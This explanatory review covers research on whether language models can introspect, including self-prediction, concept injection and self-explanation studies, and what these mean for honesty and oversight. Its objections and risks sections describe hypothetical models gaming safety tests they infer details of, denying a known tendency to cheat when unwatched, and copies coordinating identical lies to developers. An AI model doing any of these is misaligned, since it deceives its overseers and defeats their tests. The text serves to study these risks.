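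*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, applies a similar requirement to self-simulation. They think self-simulation gives a model privileged access but involves no second-order computation, in which a model represents its own states as states rather than just using them. A model can compute "Fuji" and then its second letter, "u", without representing "Fuji" as the answer it would give. A model also reads information from its internal states when it judges whether a review is positive, and this isn't usually called introspection. They contrast self-simulation with "reflective" computer programs, which can obtain descriptions of the values they hold in memory and act on those descriptions.

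This is a demanding standard, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel acknowledge that it belongs to one family of theories, in which a mind has something like an inner sense or higher-order thoughts about its states. Other philosophers explain self-knowledge with fewer assumptions. On the "transparent" view they attribute to Alex Byrne, a person finds out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain. According to the rephrasing objection, M1 does something similar when it works out what it would answer by answering. Anyone who accepts such a view of human self-knowledge has less reason to dismiss M1's predictions for being made this way.

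To make their philosophical case, Binder and colleagues follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in listing three conditions that most accounts of introspection share: it concerns mental states (mentality), only one's own (the first-person condition), and only current or very recent ones (temporal proximity).

Their argument for mentality is the weakest. They say that a model's behaviour depends entirely on the prompt and not on outside events, so facts about it are either mental or closely grounded in mental facts. But a pocket calculator's output also depends entirely on what someone types in. For the first-person condition, they rely on the requirement that M2 fails to report the fact, but a nearly identical model might report it too. Their case for temporal proximity is stronger. A model has no memory beyond its training data and the current conversation, and if self-simulation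 is correct, it works out its answer when asked. The three conditions are also only necessary, so meeting them all wouldn't answer Lindsey or Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel.

Concept injection tests access to current states more directly, because the researcher changes the state and knows what changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept such as "poetry" to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can tell that something is unusual but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess common words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials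 in which the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart when offered both options. This suggests that these models, at least, are sensitive to anything odd. The researchers had no access to the Claude models Lindsey used, which may do better. But they argue that even passing their harder test wouldn't establish second-order computation, which would ultimately take evidence from inside the network.

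## What it means for honesty and situational awareness

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the second character of an answer has no practical use. They were interested in it because the same ability, extended to harder questions, might let people learn about a model's knowledge and goals by asking it. It might also give the model information that its developers don't want it to have.

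### The case for asking the model

Binder and colleagues call a model honest if it accurately reports its beliefs and how confident it is in them. Such a model could tell a user whether it is likely to get a question right, or whether it knows any news from the last 90 days. They argue that introspection would help because training data doesn't fully determine what a model knows. Even with all of a frontier model's training data, it would be impractical to work out what the model knows in every field, because the data is so vast and varied. A model's aims can be just as hard to infer. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, developed a vindictive persona that its overseers had not intended.

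"Looking Inward" argues that a model may be better placed than an outsider to report its own internal states. It already uses these states to produce its behaviour, so it probably has representations that would help it put them into words. A human or a second model would have to learn those representations from scratch. Developers could then question a model about its assumptions and goals before releasing it.

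Developers can easily check whether a model was right to predict "o", but not whether it described its goals correctly. "Looking Inward" therefore suggests that models may need to be trained on large numbers of checkable questions and carry the skill over to questions that are hard to check. It compares this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and ideally surpasses it.

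The first step seems right. The second is plausible but less certain, because using a state and describing it are different skills (people can recognise faces without being able to explain how). "Looking Inward" acknowledges that a model might predict what it would do in a concrete situation and still be unable to state its general objectives. But the argument depends most on the carry-over.

### Moral status

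A parallel argument concerns moral status, meaning whether a model's interests matter for its own sake. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long, who both later worked on "Looking Inward", proposed asking models questions such as whether they are conscious or suffering. They recognised that such self-reports had limits, but thought introspection training might make them more reliable. In a separate 2023 paper, Long argued that language models already had some introspection-like abilities and might develop more with deliberate training. Binder and colleagues add that a model's answer deserves the weight people give to human self-reports only if it comes from knowledge of its internal states, rather than merely following from the training data.

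The October 2024 version raised this idea in its abstract and described it as speculative. The conference abstract doesn't mention moral status, and the whole discussion of benefits and risks moved from the main text to an appendix.

A reader of the forum post objected that predicting outward behaviour reveals little about something like suffering, which would require access to the model's internal processes. Binder replied that the results don't show such self-reports to be true, but that self-reports would look less promising if models had turned out to have no special access to themselves. This is fair, but it justifies only slightly more confidence in self-reports. If models predict their behaviour by simulating themselves, a model could work out whether it would say that it is suffering without learning whether the statement is true.

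### Does the training carry over?

Binder and colleagues tested whether self-prediction training helps with other kinds of self-knowledge. They used the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks by Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024). As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so it could learn the tasks without introspection.

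| Version of GPT-4o | Whole dataset | "Predict tokens" task |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Control training | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Self-prediction training | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The overall score barely changed, and the control did slightly better. Adding a prompt about the model's situation helped more than the training did, raising the untrained model's score from 0.47 to 0.50. The only clear gain was on "predict tokens", which "Looking Inward" describes as very close to self-prediction training. The training also didn't significantly help GPT-4o detect bias or judge correctness, the abilities closest to honesty.

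The honesty argument relies on a kind of generalisation that "Looking Inward" tested for and mostly didn't find. The training and test questions were both checkable, so the tests required much less generalisation than the argument does, and the training still mostly failed to generalise. This isn't conclusive, because the training covered a narrow range of questions, mostly about letters, words and multiple-choice answers, and more varied training might teach a more general skill.

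Training directly on a more useful question worked better. In the October 2024 version, models learned to predict whether the question "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. However, GPT-4o reached 76.5% after training to predict Llama, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior.

*Would this change your answer?* describes a similar result with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. After training, the models were much better at judging yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour, even on prompts from a source not used in training. A model trained on the same claims about the other model did just as well.

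In both cases a model gained useful knowledge about itself that an outsider could also learn. This is good for honesty, because a user who wants to know whether a model will give in under pressure has little reason to care where the answer comes from.

### Two objections

Binder and colleagues concede that, for their own tasks, one could simply run the model instead of asking it what it would do. Asking is worthwhile mainly for questions that running the model doesn't settle, such as those about its goals or feelings. Another reader of the forum post pointed out that nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and expected research on them to be intractable for that reason.

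One of the authors replied that some questions are easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a model would get a hard maths question right, harder with a history exam, and harder still to check which concepts it uses to solve a problem. Researchers can still gather evidence on the harder questions and average over many of them. A participant in the same discussion added that researchers doing ordinary interpretability work, which studies a model's internal workings from outside, rarely have right answers to check against either and often settle for plausible explanations. These replies work fairly well for concepts, where researchers can compare a model's report with what other tools find inside it, but less well for suffering, where people disagree about what would count as evidence.

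The second objection is that a model could have access to a fact about itself and still misreport it. Suppose a model could reliably predict that it would cheat on a task if nobody were watching. It might still deny this, perhaps because its training had rewarded reassuring answers. The self-prediction experiments don't test for such denials, because a model has no incentive to misreport the second letter of an animal's name. Introspection may be necessary for some kinds of honesty, but it doesn't guarantee them, and a model that can predict its own tendencies well could also hide them better.

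### Later attempts at useful self-reports

Later researchers have studied self-reports that people might actually want. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of choices that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then describe the tendency, although nothing in the conversation hinted at it. The study had no second model in M2's role, but one would probably have done well, since anyone who reads a long list of risky choices can tell that the chooser likes risk. The finding is useful, but these reports wouldn't count as introspection under the definition in "Looking Inward".

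Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height, and chose whichever option had the higher score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the (normalised) value of a feature. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models were actually using from a new set of choices, and asked in separate conversations how heavily the models weighed each feature. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After further training on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the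 other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The control was the original models before fine-tuning, whose reports had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). This rules out guesses based on common sense, such as that most people like high ceilings. But Plunkett and colleagues didn't train a different model on the same choices. Such a model might have done as well as the first, since the researchers recovered the weights from choices with a standard statistical method. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the models may also have stored facts about their preferences during training and then recalled them.

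Their last experiment matters more for the honesty argument because the training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before fine-tuning. This is some of the better evidence that training on self-reports can carry over to new questions, although these were still about how much weight the models gave different factors in their decisions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), from MIT and the research lab Transluce, did test other models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained "explainer" models to describe features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a concept. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The correct descriptions came from existing interpretability tools, which partly addresses the worry that nobody can check reports about internal states.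 Every feature came from Llama 3.1 8B, and they gave it to each explainer as if it were a word in the prompt. The table gives two scores out of 100. One measures agreement with the correct descriptions. The other measures how well descriptions of the model's complete internal state predict its activity. The explainers were not trained on complete internal states.

| Explainer | Features | Complete states |
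|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained its own internal activity much better than Qwen or the far larger Llama 70B did, but its close relatives did about as well. Llama 70B also improved a lot when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's internal activity into Llama's format. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from sharing an internal format, which fits the similarity objection to the original experiment. The explainer also receives the state as an input, so it doesn't have to detect anything about its own current computation. This may not matter for interpretability. *Understanding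 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an interpreter built from the target model usually works better than one built from another model.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how their output would change if someone replaced part of their internal activity or removed a hint from the prompt, and again found an advantage for self-explanation. The hint result conflicts with the "Are you sure?" experiment, in which Llama had no such advantage.

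A model's ordinary written explanations also seem to carry some information specific to that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, measuring how much each helped other models predict the first model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the unrelated model was stronger. The substitutes all came from other model families, so explanations from a closely related model might have helped as much here too.

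None of this shows that a model trained on easy questions will answer the hard ones truthfully. In her essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), Belinda Li, the first author of the MIT and Transluce study, writes that generalisation from one kind of self-explanation to another is critical and unsolved. She also points out that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so explanations that were correct at the start may no longer be correct.

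### The risks

The same abilities could make models harder to oversee. A company might keep the details of its safety tests from a model to stop it from gaming the tests. Binder and colleagues worried that a model that understands well what it knows and how it behaves might infer some of those details anyway. They also worried that copies of a model could coordinate without communicating, for example by telling the same lie when developers question them separately.

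"Looking Inward" found that training models to predict their own behavior produced no clear gain on existing tests of situational awareness. This is reassuring about that particular training, but probably because the models learned a narrow skill, which would also explain the disappointing honesty results. If a later method produces self-knowledge that carries over widely, developers should expect it to improve situational awareness too.

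Recognising a test doesn't usually require introspection. If a prompt describes an implausible company or resembles a published benchmark, a model can tell from the text alone that someone is probably testing it. Another capable model could reach the same conclusion from the same prompt, so the conclusion isn't an introspective fact under the paper's definition. The rate at which a model recognises tests therefore measures situational awareness, and provides little evidence about introspection without a comparison like the one between M1 and M2.

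Coordination between copies is more closely connected to the self-prediction result. To match another copy's answer, a copy only has to compute what it would say in the other's position, which is self-simulation, whether or not it represents its own states as states. Current models can do this much better for a single word or choice than for a long answer, so a detailed shared lie would be considerably harder for them, at least without written reasoning.
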